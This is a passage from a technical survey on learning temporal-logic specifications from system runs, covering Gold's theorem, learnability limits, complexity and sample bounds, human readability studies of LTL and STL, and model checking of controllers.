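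In *Mining Hyperproperties using Temporal Logics*, Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2023) infer hyperproperties from system executions, motivated by security policies and robustness. Eleonora Nesterini's 2025 thesis, *Specification Mining for Cyber Physical Systems*, describes this line of work as the first method for mining hyperproperties in STL. With STL, a robustness requirement can include measured distances. For example, it might require two robots that start within 0.1 metres of each other to stay within 0.5 metres of each other.

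HyperLTL formulas can be learned from recorded runs without building a model, because a set of traces can serve as an example. For requirements about all pairs of runs, an existing LTL learner could in principle learn the part of the formula after the quantifiers. That part is an ordinary LTL formula over a combined trace, which is made by pairing two traces step by step and giving each its own copy of every proposition.

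The weak point is that the labels apply to whole sets of runs. Every pair in an acceptable set is a positive example, but in an unacceptable set at least one pair must violate the requirement, and the label doesn't identify which of the 4,950 pairs in a set of 100 runs it is. An expert could label individual pairs instead, although someone who can recognise a leak in a pair of runs may be able to write the secrecy formula directly.

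L\* learns by asking a teacher queries. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) proves that no algorithm can answer its equivalence queries for all of HyperLTL, so the paper considers restricted parts of the logic, such as safety formulas with only "for all" quantifiers. Checking a finished system against a HyperLTL formula is possible but can take a lot of computation.

### Explainability as a hyperproperty

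Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, use hyperproperties to specify when a system's decisions are explainable. In their hiring example, an applicant submits a job type and a gender, a recruiter chooses a preferred combination, and the applicant gets an offer if the two combinations match. One requirement is that whenever applicants are rejected, they know of some change to their application that would have led to an offer.

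In this setting, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds on every run that looks the same to that agent so far, so checking knowledge requires comparing runs. Suppose a woman applies for an IT job when the recruiter wants a woman in sales. If she sees the recruiter's preference afterwards, she knows that applying for sales would have led to an offer. If the preference stays hidden, her run looks the same as one in which the recruiter wanted a man in accounting, and no single change leads to an offer on both runs.

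The explainable and unexplainable versions of this system have the same states, transitions and traces. They differ only in what the applicant can observe. A learner that receives only traces therefore cannot recover the requirement, and examples for it would have to include a record of who sees which propositions. (Knowing what would have worked doesn't make the outcome fair, since the applicant may learn that she was rejected for being a woman.)

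Giving one agent more information can also reduce another's privacy. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, study an auction in which the price falls until somebody bids. A losing bidder who sees only her own bids and the auctioneer's actions can't tell how much earlier she should have bid. Making all bids public solves this but reveals the other bidders' behaviour. Their logic can express both the explanation a bidder should receive and the information that should stay private. Their prototype checks systems with up to several thousand states against such requirements.

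In both works, people write the requirements and an algorithm checks them. To infer such a requirement from examples, a learner would need systems that users had judged explainable or unexplainable, and a model of what each user could observe.

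## Whether trajectories determine the specification

Every method described so far returns a specification that fits its examples. Staying with LTL, a weaker logic with fewer candidates, does little to make the intended specification easier to find. The main reasons why trajectories do not determine the specification apply to formulas and automata alike, and E. Mark Gold proved the best-known result ten years before Pnueli proposed LTL.

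### Positive examples only

Often only positive examples are available. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* points out that collecting negative examples from medical devices or self-driving cars could mean injuring patients or hitting pedestrians. But the smallest formula that fits any set of positive examples is "true", as Neider and Roy note, so a learner needs some other basis for choosing a narrower formula.

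In 1967 Gold asked whether an unlimited supply of positive examples would be enough to identify a language. In his model, the learner sees traces from an unknown language one at a time, in any order, and every trace in the language eventually appears. After each trace the learner guesses a language, and it succeeds if from some point on its guess is always the right one. It doesn't have to know that it has succeeded. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) states Gold's result that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language.

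LTLf defines the star-free languages, which include every finite language because a formula can spell out the traces in any finite set step by step. They also include infinite languages, such as the one defined by "true". By Gold's theorem, no learner can therefore identify every LTLf specification in the limit from positive examples alone. The same is true of DFAs and everything more expressive.

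Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a version of the proof that needs only a growing chain of languages and their union. For the delivery robot, let Lₙ be "the robot delivers within the first n steps". Each Lₙ is part of the next, and their union is "the robot eventually delivers". Now imagine an opponent who chooses which traces the learner sees:

1. The opponent shows traces from L₁ until the learner guesses L₁.
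2. The opponent then switches to traces from L₂. This is allowed, because everything shown so far also belongs to L₂. When the learner guesses L₂, the opponent moves on to L₃, and so on.
3. If the learner never makes the right guess at some stage n, the opponent keeps showing traces from Lₙ forever, and the learner fails on Lₙ. This is what happens to a learner that jumps to "eventually" and stays there.
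4. If the learner makes the right guess at every stage, it changes its mind infinitely often. All the traces it sees satisfy "eventually", and the opponent can make sure that every such trace appears at some point. The learner therefore fails on "eventually".

Johnson stresses that the proof covers learners with any bias, strategy or memory limit, so a preference for small formulas doesn't help.

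With examples labelled positive or negative, a learner that tries candidates in a fixed order eventually settles on the right one, because some label eventually rules out each earlier wrong candidate. According to the abstract of Gold's paper in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, labelled examples are enough to learn even the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class than the regular languages. The difficulty of learning from positive examples alone therefore comes from the lack of negative examples, not from the expressive power of the class.

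### Which classes escape Gold's theorem

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out when a class of languages can be learned from positive examples alone. A **tell-tale** for a language L is a finite set of traces from L such that no language in the class both contains the set and is a proper subset of L. After seeing a tell-tale for L, the learner can guess L without the risk that the correct language is a proper subset of L. Lange and colleagues report that every language in a learnable class has a tell-tale. Conversely, a class is learnable if an algorithm can list the members of each tell-tale, even if it can't determine when the list is complete.

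In the delivery example, a single trace in which the first delivery comes at step n is a tell-tale for Lₙ. "Eventually" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of traces has a latest first delivery, and a deadline at that step also fits the set. If the class excludes "eventually", the learner need only guess the tightest deadline that fits the traces so far, much as the parameter-fitting methods for STL do.

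Angluin also studied regular expressions built from single letters using only concatenation and "one or more repetitions". Their languages are learnable from positive examples, because each trace belongs to only finitely many of them. If "one or more" becomes "zero or more", the class is no longer learnable for alphabets with at least two letters. The learnable class includes (aa)⁺, which for the robot means an even, non-zero number of consecutive pickups. LTLf can't express this property. So positive examples can be enough to learn a class that includes counting properties, although they are not enough to learn LTLf.

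### A size limit

*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* builds on a 2018 proposal by Avellaneda and Petrenko. The user sets a maximum size n, and the learner looks for a DFA with at most n states that accepts all the examples and is as specific as possible, meaning that no other DFA within the limit accepts all the examples but only a proper subset of the traces this one accepts. The learner starts with the DFA that accepts every trace and repeatedly uses a SAT solver to find a more specific one, until none exists. The paper also adapts the idea to LTLf formulas.

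The choice of n matters a lot. Suppose the log contains three good runs, with 0, 2 and 4 pickups, and the learner considers only the number of pickups.

| Largest number of states allowed | Most specific rules that fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any number of pickups |
| 2 or 3 | An even number |
| 4 | An even number, or alternatively "zero, or any number not divisible by 3" |
| 5 | Three different rules, one of which is "an even number" |
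| 6 or more | Exactly 0, 2 or 4 |

A rule with too few states allows every run, and one with too many allows only the runs in the log. With four states, there are two most specific rules, neither of which contains the other, and the learner returns only one of them. A good run with six pickups would eliminate the rule about divisibility by 3.

Only finitely many DFAs fit within a size limit, so if the true rule is among them, enough positive examples will identify it. If the true rule needs more states than the limit allows, no number of positive examples will. The user may not find out which case applies, because positive examples can't show that a rule is too permissive.

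In 2001, François Denis weakened Gold's opponent by assuming that the examples tend to be simple, meaning that they have short descriptions for someone who knows the target. Regular languages then become learnable from positive examples with high probability. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest that DISS is a practical version of this idea for agents in an MDP, if one assumes that the demonstrations are positive examples. The assumption is reasonable when the demonstrator is trying to teach, but much less so for a log recorded for another purpose.

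### Runs that end too soon

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formally distinguished safety and liveness properties of infinite traces in 1985. A property is a **safety** property if every violation has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "Never collide" is a safety property because nothing a robot does after a collision can undo it. A property is a **liveness** property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "Eventually deliver" is a liveness property because a robot that hasn't delivered yet may still deliver. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

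The delivery requirement from the first section combines "no second pickup before a delivery" with "every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery". A log can refute the first part, but no log, however long, can refute the second. A person who labels a run as bad because the delivery is late must therefore already have a rough deadline in mind.

Whether a finite log can refute a property has little to do with whether LTL can express it. LTL can't express "the brakes are checked at every tenth step, and possibly at others", but this is a safety property, and a single missed check refutes it. LTL can easily express "the robot returns to its charger infinitely often", but no finite log can refute it.

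Learners can work around the problem only by assuming something about how the run continues. When an example ends in a loop, the learner assumes that the loop repeats forever. Under LTLf, the run ends where the log ends, so a log that stops two seconds before the delivery counts as a violation. Asking the user for a deadline is often better, because "within 60 seconds" is a safety property. Real-time logics can state deadlines directly, so leaving LTL helps a little here. It makes the problem worse for hyperproperties that require every run to have a partner, because no finite set of runs can refute them.

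### Hazards that never come up

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a "fundamental limitation of demonstrations". If two tasks lead to very similar behaviour in a workspace, demonstrations there can't distinguish them without strong prior assumptions or other information. For example, behaviour in a grid without lava can't show that the robot must avoid lava.

A teacher who labels runs has the same problem if all the runs come from one environment. Roy and Huang call two formulas equivalent relative to an environment if they agree on every trace possible there. When their learner works in an environment, the formula it returns is guaranteed to be equivalent to the target only in this weaker sense.

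Suppose a door opens only for a robot that has picked up the key. Two possible requirements are

- F key, which means that the robot picks up the key at some point
- ¬open U key, which means that it does so and doesn't open the door before then

The two formulas agree on every possible run, because the door can't open before the robot has the key. Preferring small formulas usually prevents overfitting, but here it leads the learner to return F key, which omits the rule about the door. If someone later fits a door without a lock, the robot can open it before getting the key and still satisfy the learned formula.

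The environment also makes learning easier, because the learner has fewer differences to query. This may partly explain why Roy and Huang's learner needed fewer labels in the environments than over arbitrary traces. Reward machines have a similar limit, because policy-equivalent machines produce the same behaviour in a given environment.

More data helps if a hazard is rare, but not if it is absent from the environment. If one run in a thousand crosses a wet floor, a log of 100 independent runs has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one such run, and a log of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance.

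### States that the labels merge

Suppose the user lets the robot drive over water but not over oil, and the labelling function marks both as "slippery". Two runs that differ only in whether the robot drives over water or oil then have the same trace, so every specification either accepts both or rejects both.

If the user labels both runs, the same trace becomes both a positive and a negative example, so the conflict is at least visible. Learners designed for noisy data can hide it. Neider and Roy describe one that minimises the share of examples the formula misclassifies, and such a learner would treat some of the user's correct labels as mistakes. With only positive examples, no conflict would appear.

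Leaving LTL makes this limit more serious because more expressive specifications need more detailed records. The two drinks machines become indistinguishable when the labelling function gives every state after the coin is inserted the same label. Learners for real-time properties need the time of each event, and learners for one-counter automata may need the counter's values.

Shehab and colleagues learn the labels from raw states instead of writing a labelling function by hand, but somebody still has to decide what a state contains. In their grid worlds, a state is the robot's cell. If the state doesn't include information about oil, the learned labels can't represent it either. The learned labels also have no names, and observing the robot further can't provide them.

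### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Methods that infer a task from actions need a model of how reliably the agent carries out its task. In DISS, the parameter λ represents this reliability, with larger values for more reliable agents. The wrong value can change the inferred task.

Suppose that every action has its intended effect and that 10,000 runs are possible. The robot makes its delivery in 1,000 of them, and in 100 of those it also stays out of corridor B. Someone demonstrates ten deliveries, nine that avoid the corridor and one that goes through it. The maximum-entropy model gives the following values for the total surprise of the demonstrations (lower is better).

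| Assumed λ | Surprise if the task is "deliver" | Surprise if the task is "deliver and avoid corridor B" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.1 | 56.1 |
| 30 | 69.1 | 76.1 |

Explaining why nine runs avoided the corridor gains the second task about 23 points in total, but treating the tenth as a mistake loses it λ points. A learner that assumes λ = 10 therefore infers that the corridor is forbidden, while one that assumes λ = 30 infers that it is allowed. With 100 demonstrations in the same proportions, the score differences grow from 13 and 7 points to 130 and 70, so each learner becomes more confident in its own answer.

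One remedy is to estimate the agent's reliability. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest using the share of demonstrations that satisfy the candidate task, if there are enough demonstrations. In their experiments they fixed λ at 10, and got nearly identical results when they instead adjusted it so that the agent would succeed about 80% of the time. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but it comes from a single small grid with one or two demonstrations.

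Estimating λ doesn't help if the agent's mistakes are not random. A driver who wrongly believes that corridor B is closed will avoid it on every run, and no value of λ distinguishes this belief from a rule that forbids the corridor.

An agent's memory can mislead a learner in a similar way. Shehab and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may need memory either because its task has several stages or because it can't observe everything at once. Their method is designed to find the first kind of memory. If a robot skips room C because it remembers that the room was empty, the learner might mistake that memory for a stage of the task.

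None of this depends on the specification language. DISS can search for formulas as well as automata, and either search would use the same wrong model of the agent. A learner that uses labelled traces doesn't need a model of the agent, but it depends on a person labelling the traces correctly.

### What each limit needs

| Problem | Would more runs of the same kind help? | What else would help? |
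|---|---|---|
| Only positive examples | Yes, if the true rule fits within a size limit | Negative examples, or questions to a teacher |
| Runs that end too soon | Not for liveness properties | A deadline from the user |
| Hazards that never come up | Only if the hazard is rare, not absent | A new environment, or a rule stated by the user |
| Merged states | No, although conflicting labels may reveal the problem | More detailed labels or better sensors |
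| A wrong model of the demonstrator | No, they can make the learner more confident in the wrong task | Labels from a teacher, or independent evidence about the demonstrator's mistakes |

Questions to a teacher can also cover hazards that are absent from the environment if the learner may ask about impossible runs. For example, a user can reject "the robot drives through lava" even if the robot's environment has no lava. However, the learner then has more differences to ask about, and some of the runs may look strange to the person judging them.

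A sentence from the user takes less effort to provide, but its value depends on how the learner uses it. Roy and Huang's learner can use a hint only to decide which candidates to compare first. A wrong hint then does no lasting harm, but a correct one can't add a rule about an absent hazard, because the learner discards any rival that agrees with its current formula on all possible runs. The learner can also use a stated requirement to exclude candidates, but when it works in an environment, it checks them against the requirement only on short runs possible there, so "never touch lava" excludes nothing if there is no lava. The user would do better to add "∧ G ¬lava" to the learned formula by hand, which works as long as the labelling function has a proposition for lava.

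## What greater expressive power costs in computing, data and readability

Most of the reasons why trajectories fail to determine a specification apply to every formalism, so they give little reason to prefer one to another. Search time, the number of examples needed and readability might give a better reason. LTL has much less of an advantage over automata on these points than one might expect, which weakens the case for putting up with a logic that can't count.

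### Small formulas are hard to find too

Learners for formulas and learners for automata both need to determine whether any specification within a given size limit is consistent with a set of positive and negative examples. A computer can quickly check a proposed specification by running it on the examples. Problems whose answers can be checked in polynomial time form the class NP, and the **NP-complete** problems are the hardest of them. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all problems in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the open question of whether P equals NP.

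Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether a DFA within a given size limit is consistent with the examples is NP-complete. Without the size limit, the problem is easier, and RPNI always finds a consistent DFA in polynomial time. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1993 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA whose number of states is at most a fixed power of the minimum, such as its square or cube. RPNI therefore can't guarantee such a bound, although its automata may often be small in practice.

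LTL has the same problem. In *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas*, Bordais, Neider and Roy prove that learning is NP-complete for all three logics if formulas may contain any number of binary operators, such as "and", "or" and "until". One of their proofs reduces the hitting set problem, which was already known to be NP-complete, to learning a formula. A slightly simplified version goes as follows.

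Suppose a warehouse has four alarms and has had three incidents. The first set off alarms 1, 2 and 3, the second set off 2 and 4, and the third set off 1 and 4. Are there two alarms such that every incident set off at least one of them? This becomes a learning problem if each incident is a positive example in which the alarms it set off ring at every step, and there is one negative example in which no alarms ring.

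The formula alarm1 ∨ alarm4 has size 3 and is consistent, so alarms 1 and 4 solve the problem. Conversely, any consistent formula must contain at least one alarm from each incident, because otherwise it would give the same result for that incident as for silence. A formula of size 3 can contain at most two alarms, so the alarms in any consistent formula of that size solve the problem. The same construction works for any number of alarms and incidents.

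Nothing in these examples changes over time. The hard part is choosing which propositions to include in the formula, and using weaker temporal operators doesn't make that easier. The argument also applies to PSL and MTL, because their extra operators can't make a formula depend on an alarm it leaves out.

NP-completeness is only a rough guide to running time. It doesn't prove that the search takes exponential time or that typical samples are hard. It also doesn't reflect practical differences between formalisms, such as the PSL learner's more frequent timeouts.

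### What limiting the binary operators changes

The logics do differ in another case that Bordais and colleagues consider, where formulas have no "until" and the number of "and"s, "or"s and similar operators has a limit fixed in advance.

| Temporal operators allowed | LTL | CTL | ATL with two agents | ATL with more agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any set that includes X | Polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
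| F and G, but not X | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Only F, or only G | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

LTL is easy to search because long chains of temporal operators simplify. F F p means the same as F p, F G F p means the same as G F p, and any X can move to the front. Every chain is therefore equivalent to some number of X's followed by at most two other operators. With ten propositions and formulas of size at most 10, there are at most 1,000 candidates without binary operators, so a computer can try them all. Each binary operator the user allows multiplies the number of candidates.

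In CTL, each X is paired with either "on every run" or "on at least one run", so a chain of 20 X's has about a million versions, no two of them equivalent. In ATL, even chains of F can't always be simplified, because "agent 1 can bring it about that agent 2 can bring about p" is different from either agent being able to bring about p alone. With two agents and only F, there are still few enough chains to try, but adding G or a third agent makes them too numerous again.

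So the ability to describe choices does have a drawback, at least when formulas are otherwise restricted. The restricted version of LTL can still express some useful requirements, such as that if a system settles into a certain mode, it eventually settles into a matching target state. The LTL learner Scarlet searches a similar part of the logic. But the delivery robot's requirement, as written, contains "until", which the restricted version doesn't allow.

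### Predicting verdicts instead of finding specifications

If standard cryptographic assumptions are true, learning is still hard in the worst case even when the learner can return any program that predicts whether a new trace is acceptable, rather than a small specification. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed this in 1989.

Some DFAs of moderate size can read an encrypted message, written as a trace in a suitable form, and return a verdict that reveals one bit of the original. If the cipher is a public-key one such as RSA, anyone can produce labelled examples by encrypting their own messages. A polynomial-time learner that used these examples to predict new verdicts even slightly better than chance would help to break the cipher.

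Kearns and Valiant proved the same for formulas of propositional logic. These are LTL formulas without temporal operators, so the result also applies to LTL. LTL is harder to learn than DFAs when the learner may ask about traces of its choice. L\* can then learn DFAs in polynomial time, with random tests in place of equivalence queries, but Angluin and Michael Kharitonov proved in 1991 that propositional formulas remain hard to learn in this setting, under similar assumptions.

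L\* is fast relative to the size of the DFA, but a short formula may correspond to an enormous DFA. In the worst case, the difficulty depends more on how much a short specification can express than on whether the language can count.

### How large the answer can get

Some samples have no consistent formula in the chosen logic or fragment, so a learner that tries formulas in order of size needs to know when to stop. Bordais and Neider show that if a consistent formula exists, there is one of size at most 2ⁿ, where n is the total number of positions in the examples. If two subformulas are true at exactly the same positions, either can replace the other without changing whether the formula holds on any example. Repeating this gives a consistent formula in which every subformula is true at a different set of positions. There are 2ⁿ possible sets, which gives the bound.

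The delivery robot's first sample had traces of length 2, 1 and 3, so the limit is 2⁶ = 64. The formula X deliver, with size 2, is already consistent, so the limit is much higher than needed here, but it guarantees that the search ends.

| What the learner returns | What n counts | Upper limit on the smallest consistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| DFA | Positions in the traces | Proportional to n |
| Formula in full LTL | Positions in the traces | Polynomial in n |
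| Formula in a fragment of LTL | Positions in the traces | 2ⁿ |
| Formula in CTL, ATL or PCTL (a probabilistic version of CTL) | States in the example models | 2ⁿ |

DFAs have the best limit in the table even though they are more expressive than LTL on finite traces. A DFA can always store the examples as a prefix tree. For the delivery sample, the tree takes six states, and the DFA needs one more for all other traces.

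To get more useful formulas, people often restrict LTL to fragments in which a learner can't simply list the differences between examples, for instance by removing negation and allowing "and" but not "or". Bordais and Neider prove that some samples then force very large formulas, so the exponential limit for fragments is not just a weakness of the proof. Their examples repeat in loops of different prime lengths. Loops of 2, 3, 5 and 7 steps total 17 steps, but they all return to their starting points together only every 210 steps. The size of the smallest consistent formula grows roughly in line with the larger number.

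For CTL, the two drinks machines have nine states in total, which gives a size limit of 512, whereas the smallest consistent formula found earlier had size 3. But for restricted versions of modal logic, a close relative of CTL, some samples require formulas of exponential size.

Bordais and Neider also turn their argument into a method that searches through patterns instead of formulas. For modal logic this takes exponential time, while trying every formula up to the size limit could take doubly exponential time. Bolt, the LTLf learner, already works partly this way.

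The replacement argument fails for LTL formulas if the examples are whole models instead of traces. An LTL formula is true in a state of a model when it holds on every run from that state. Two formulas can be true in the same states while their negations are true in different states, so one can't safely replace the other. Bordais and Neider avoid this problem by allowing "not", "or", "eventually" and "until" only in restricted forms, which makes the logic less expressive.

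### How many examples it takes

A larger class of candidates gives a learner more ways to fit the examples by accident. The standard measure of this is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. It resembles the bound for testing a finished automaton, but it has to cover every candidate the learner might return. Again, τ is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it.

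1. A candidate with an error rate above τ classifies m random examples correctly with probability at most (1 − τ)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−τm).
2. If there are N candidates, the probability that any such bad candidate fits all the examples is at most N × e^(−τm).
3. This is at most δ when m ≥ (1/τ)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

A DFA with n states and k letters has kn transitions. Each transition can lead to any of the n states, and each state may or may not be accepting, so with the starting state fixed there are at most N = n^(kn) × 2ⁿ automata. The automaton for the brake check at every tenth step has n = 11 and k = 2, so ln N is about 60.4. With τ and δ both at 5 per cent, 1,268 random labelled traces are enough. For the single DFA that also checks the battery at every seventh step, with 71 states and four letters, the figure rises to about 25,300.

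A similar count works for formulas. In an LTL formula with p propositions, node i can be a proposition, one of four unary operators (¬, X, F, G) applied to an earlier node, or one of four binary operators (∧, ∨, →, U) applied to two earlier nodes. That gives p + 4(i − 1) + 4(i − 1)² options for node i, and multiplying these numbers over all nodes gives an upper limit on N. PSL adds one unary operator, the star, and three binary operators for concatenation, choice and triggers.

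The delivery requirement has seven subformulas, and its DFA has three states. The table shows how many random examples are enough for each class when τ and δ are both 5 per cent.

| Candidates | Two propositions | Ten propositions |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formulas of size at most 7 | 551 | 607 |
| PSL formulas of size at most 7 | 606 | 655 |
| DFAs with 3 states | 366 | About 67,600 |

Adding regular expressions to the logic, which lets it count, increases the number by only about a tenth. The number is high for the DFA only with ten propositions, because the DFA needs a separate letter for every set of propositions.

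These numbers are enough for any learner that returns a consistent candidate, though a particular learner may need fewer examples. Like the earlier bound, they apply only if future traces come from the same source as the examples. Roy and Huang's experiments showed that learners that choose their own traces can need far fewer labels. For parity automata, however, the best general guarantee requires exponentially many examples. A specification that is right about 95 per cent of traces may still be wrong about every trace that contains a collision.

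### Does small mean readable?

Readability is a common reason for preferring LTL and one of the reasons learners look for the smallest formula. In their 2023 proof that learning temporal formulas is NP-hard, Bordais and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor and call small formulas "less complex and thus easy to understand". They repeat the point in their later paper on complexity and add that too many binary operators could make a formula hard to understand, whatever its size. This sounds plausible, but hardly anyone has tested it.

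*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tests how well people understand LTL itself. The project began after two members of the team attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed. The team first tested 90 students to find questions that people often got wrong. They then put the best of these to 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and another 11 students, who explained their reasoning aloud.

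| Share of incorrect answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Translating English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was clearly harder than reading them, which is a reason to learn them from examples. The most common writing mistake was leaving out "always". But people also misread very small formulas. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 thought, at least once, that "x until y", a formula of size 3, could be true even if y never happens.

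This mistake would be serious for the delivery robot, because someone who made it would think that "¬pickup U deliver" in the requirement allows the robot to keep an object forever. The longer formula (¬pickup U deliver) ∧ F deliver means the same and makes the obligation to deliver explicit. A learner that minimises formula size would never return the longer version, although it would probably be safer to show such a reader.

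Some participants were also wrong about what LTL can express. In the first round, participants answered four times that an English sentence had no LTL translation, and in all four cases it did. The study didn't include any properties that LTL can't express, so it doesn't show whether people would recognise those.

### Can people check a specification?

A user has to read a formula correctly and also decide whether the specification rules out everything it should. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this second skill with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions from a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, each with an STL specification for the blue team. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some of those plans could lose, or no plan met it.

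Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually made the more dangerous error of accepting specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that they may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Participants familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

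Siu and colleagues also compared specifications presented as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. So unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem, and translating a learned formula into English may make users happier without helping them find its faults.

Size didn't significantly predict accuracy either. This is only weak evidence against the idea that small formulas are easier, because all the specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, and people made slightly more mistakes on the more complex ones. But it does suggest that shortening a formula somewhat won't be enough to make it checkable.

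Training has not solved the problem so far. In *STL*, a follow-up with the same main title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, higher than in the earlier study. But participants who got active learning, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than those who got none, so the higher score is no evidence that the method worked.

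Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors. Earlier experiments by other researchers with Z, another specification language, gave reasons to doubt such claims. In one, students on a specification course were right 89 per cent of the time when identifying symbols, but only 63 per cent of the time on incomplete operations.

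None of the studies of LTL and STL showed people an automaton or a PSL formula, so a three-state diagram may be easier to check than the equivalent LTL formula, or regular expressions may be harder than their supporters think. Until someone compares these notations, readability is a weak argument for LTL over the alternatives.

Siu and colleagues suggest letting people choose between several specifications and showing them example runs alongside. The earlier LTL study gives some support for using runs. When its 57 students had to decide whether a trace satisfied a formula, 64 of their 513 answers (about 12 per cent) showed a misconception. Roy and Huang's learner makes the task simpler still, because the user only labels runs and never has to read a formula.

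## Whether a learned controller can be proved to meet the specification

People who struggle to judge a specification by reading it can still use a program to check a controller against it. *Model checking* does this by searching for a run that violates the specification. If the controller and its environment have finitely many states and the search finds none, this proves that the controller meets the specification on runs of any length. The method works equally well whether the specification is an LTL formula or an automaton that counts. Some richer specifications are difficult to check, and neural controllers are difficult to check against any specification.

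### Searching for a bad run

Suppose p means that the robot checks its brakes, which it must do at every second step. The controller starts in state A, where the robot checks its brakes, and then moves to state B, where the robot drives for one step. If no parcel is waiting, the controller returns to A. If one is waiting, it goes to C, where the robot loads the parcel and checks its brakes again, and then returns to A. The environment model allows a parcel at any time, so B can lead to either A or C.

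The automaton for this property has the states Due, Free and Broken. A model checker runs the controller and the automaton side by side and treats each pair of states as one state of a larger machine, the **product**. The table gives the automaton's state before it reads the current step.

| Controller and automaton | Is p true? | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, Due | Yes | B, Free |
| B, Free | No | A, Due or C, Due |
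| C, Due | Yes | A, Free |
| A, Free | Yes | B, Due |
| B, Due | No | Any pair with Broken |

The shortest bad run is A, B, C, A, B, which has no brake check at position 4. The controller is in the same state at positions 1 and 4, but the two visits are different states of the product because the automaton tracks whether the position is even or odd.

One way to repair the controller is to send it from C to B instead of A. The search then reaches only the first three pairs in the table and never reaches Broken, so the repaired controller meets the requirement on every run.

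The product has at most the controller's number of states times the automaton's, which is nine here. Checking the brakes at every tenth step takes an 11-state automaton, so a controller with a million states would give at most 11 million pairs. The search takes time proportional to the number of transitions between these pairs.

For infinite traces, model checkers use a Büchi automaton that accepts the violations, and look for a reachable loop that passes through an accepting state. They handle LTL this way too, by translating the negated formula into an automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. A learned DFA doesn't need this step, since swapping its accepting and rejecting states gives an automaton for the violations. Regular properties outside LTL therefore need no new machinery. (A Büchi automaton that offers several next states is less convenient, because an automaton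 for its violations can be exponentially larger.)

The product construction also applies when the environment is random. In *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) state the general result that the original system satisfies an omega-regular property with exactly the probability that the product satisfies the automaton's acceptance condition. If the product is finite, standard tools can compute this probability.

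### Where leaving LTL makes checking harder

The table shows what changes with the specification. The controller has finitely many states, except in the last two rows, where it is a timed automaton.

| Specification | Can an algorithm always decide whether the controller meets it? | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| DFA | Yes | Proportional to the size of the product |
| LTL formula | Yes | Exponential in the length of the formula |
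| CTL formula | Yes | Proportional to the controller's size times the formula's |
| Visibly pushdown automaton | Yes | Polynomial if deterministic, otherwise exponential |
| General context-free grammar | No | |
| HyperLTL formula | Yes | Can rise by an exponential with each quantifier alternation |
| MTL formula over dense time | No | |
| Metric Interval Temporal Logic formula | Yes | Exponential memory |

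A context-free grammar can describe matched calls and returns, but no algorithm can decide, for every grammar and controller, whether the controller produces only traces the grammar accepts. If the controller can produce every possible trace, for example, the algorithm would have to decide whether the grammar accepts every trace, which is undecidable. If the grammar describes the forbidden traces instead, an algorithm can always decide whether a finite-state controller produces any of them. With visibly pushdown automata, the check is decidable whether the automaton describes the allowed traces or the forbidden ones, because each automaton can be converted into another that accepts exactly the traces it rejects. This is a good reason to learn visibly pushdown automata when the log already marks calls and returns.

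How hard it is to check a controller against a HyperLTL formula depends on how the formula's quantifiers alternate. The secrecy requirement for the delivery robot begins with two "for all" quantifiers, so a model checker can run two copies of the controller side by side and look for a pair of runs that violates the requirement. A controller with 1,000 states gives a million pairs of states. If every run must instead have a partner with a different customer's name, the formula has a "for all" followed by a "there exists". The checker then has to describe all the runs that have no partner, which can take exponentially more states, and each further alternation can add another exponential increase.

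MTL is undecidable over dense time because it can require something to happen *exactly* one second later. A second can contain any number of events, so a formula can encode a computer's memory in one second of events and require the next second to encode the memory after one more step. Deciding whether such a formula can be true would solve the halting problem. Metric Interval Temporal Logic rules out exact times, which practical requirements rarely need, but allows bounds such as "within 2.5 seconds."

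### Neural controllers and reachable sets

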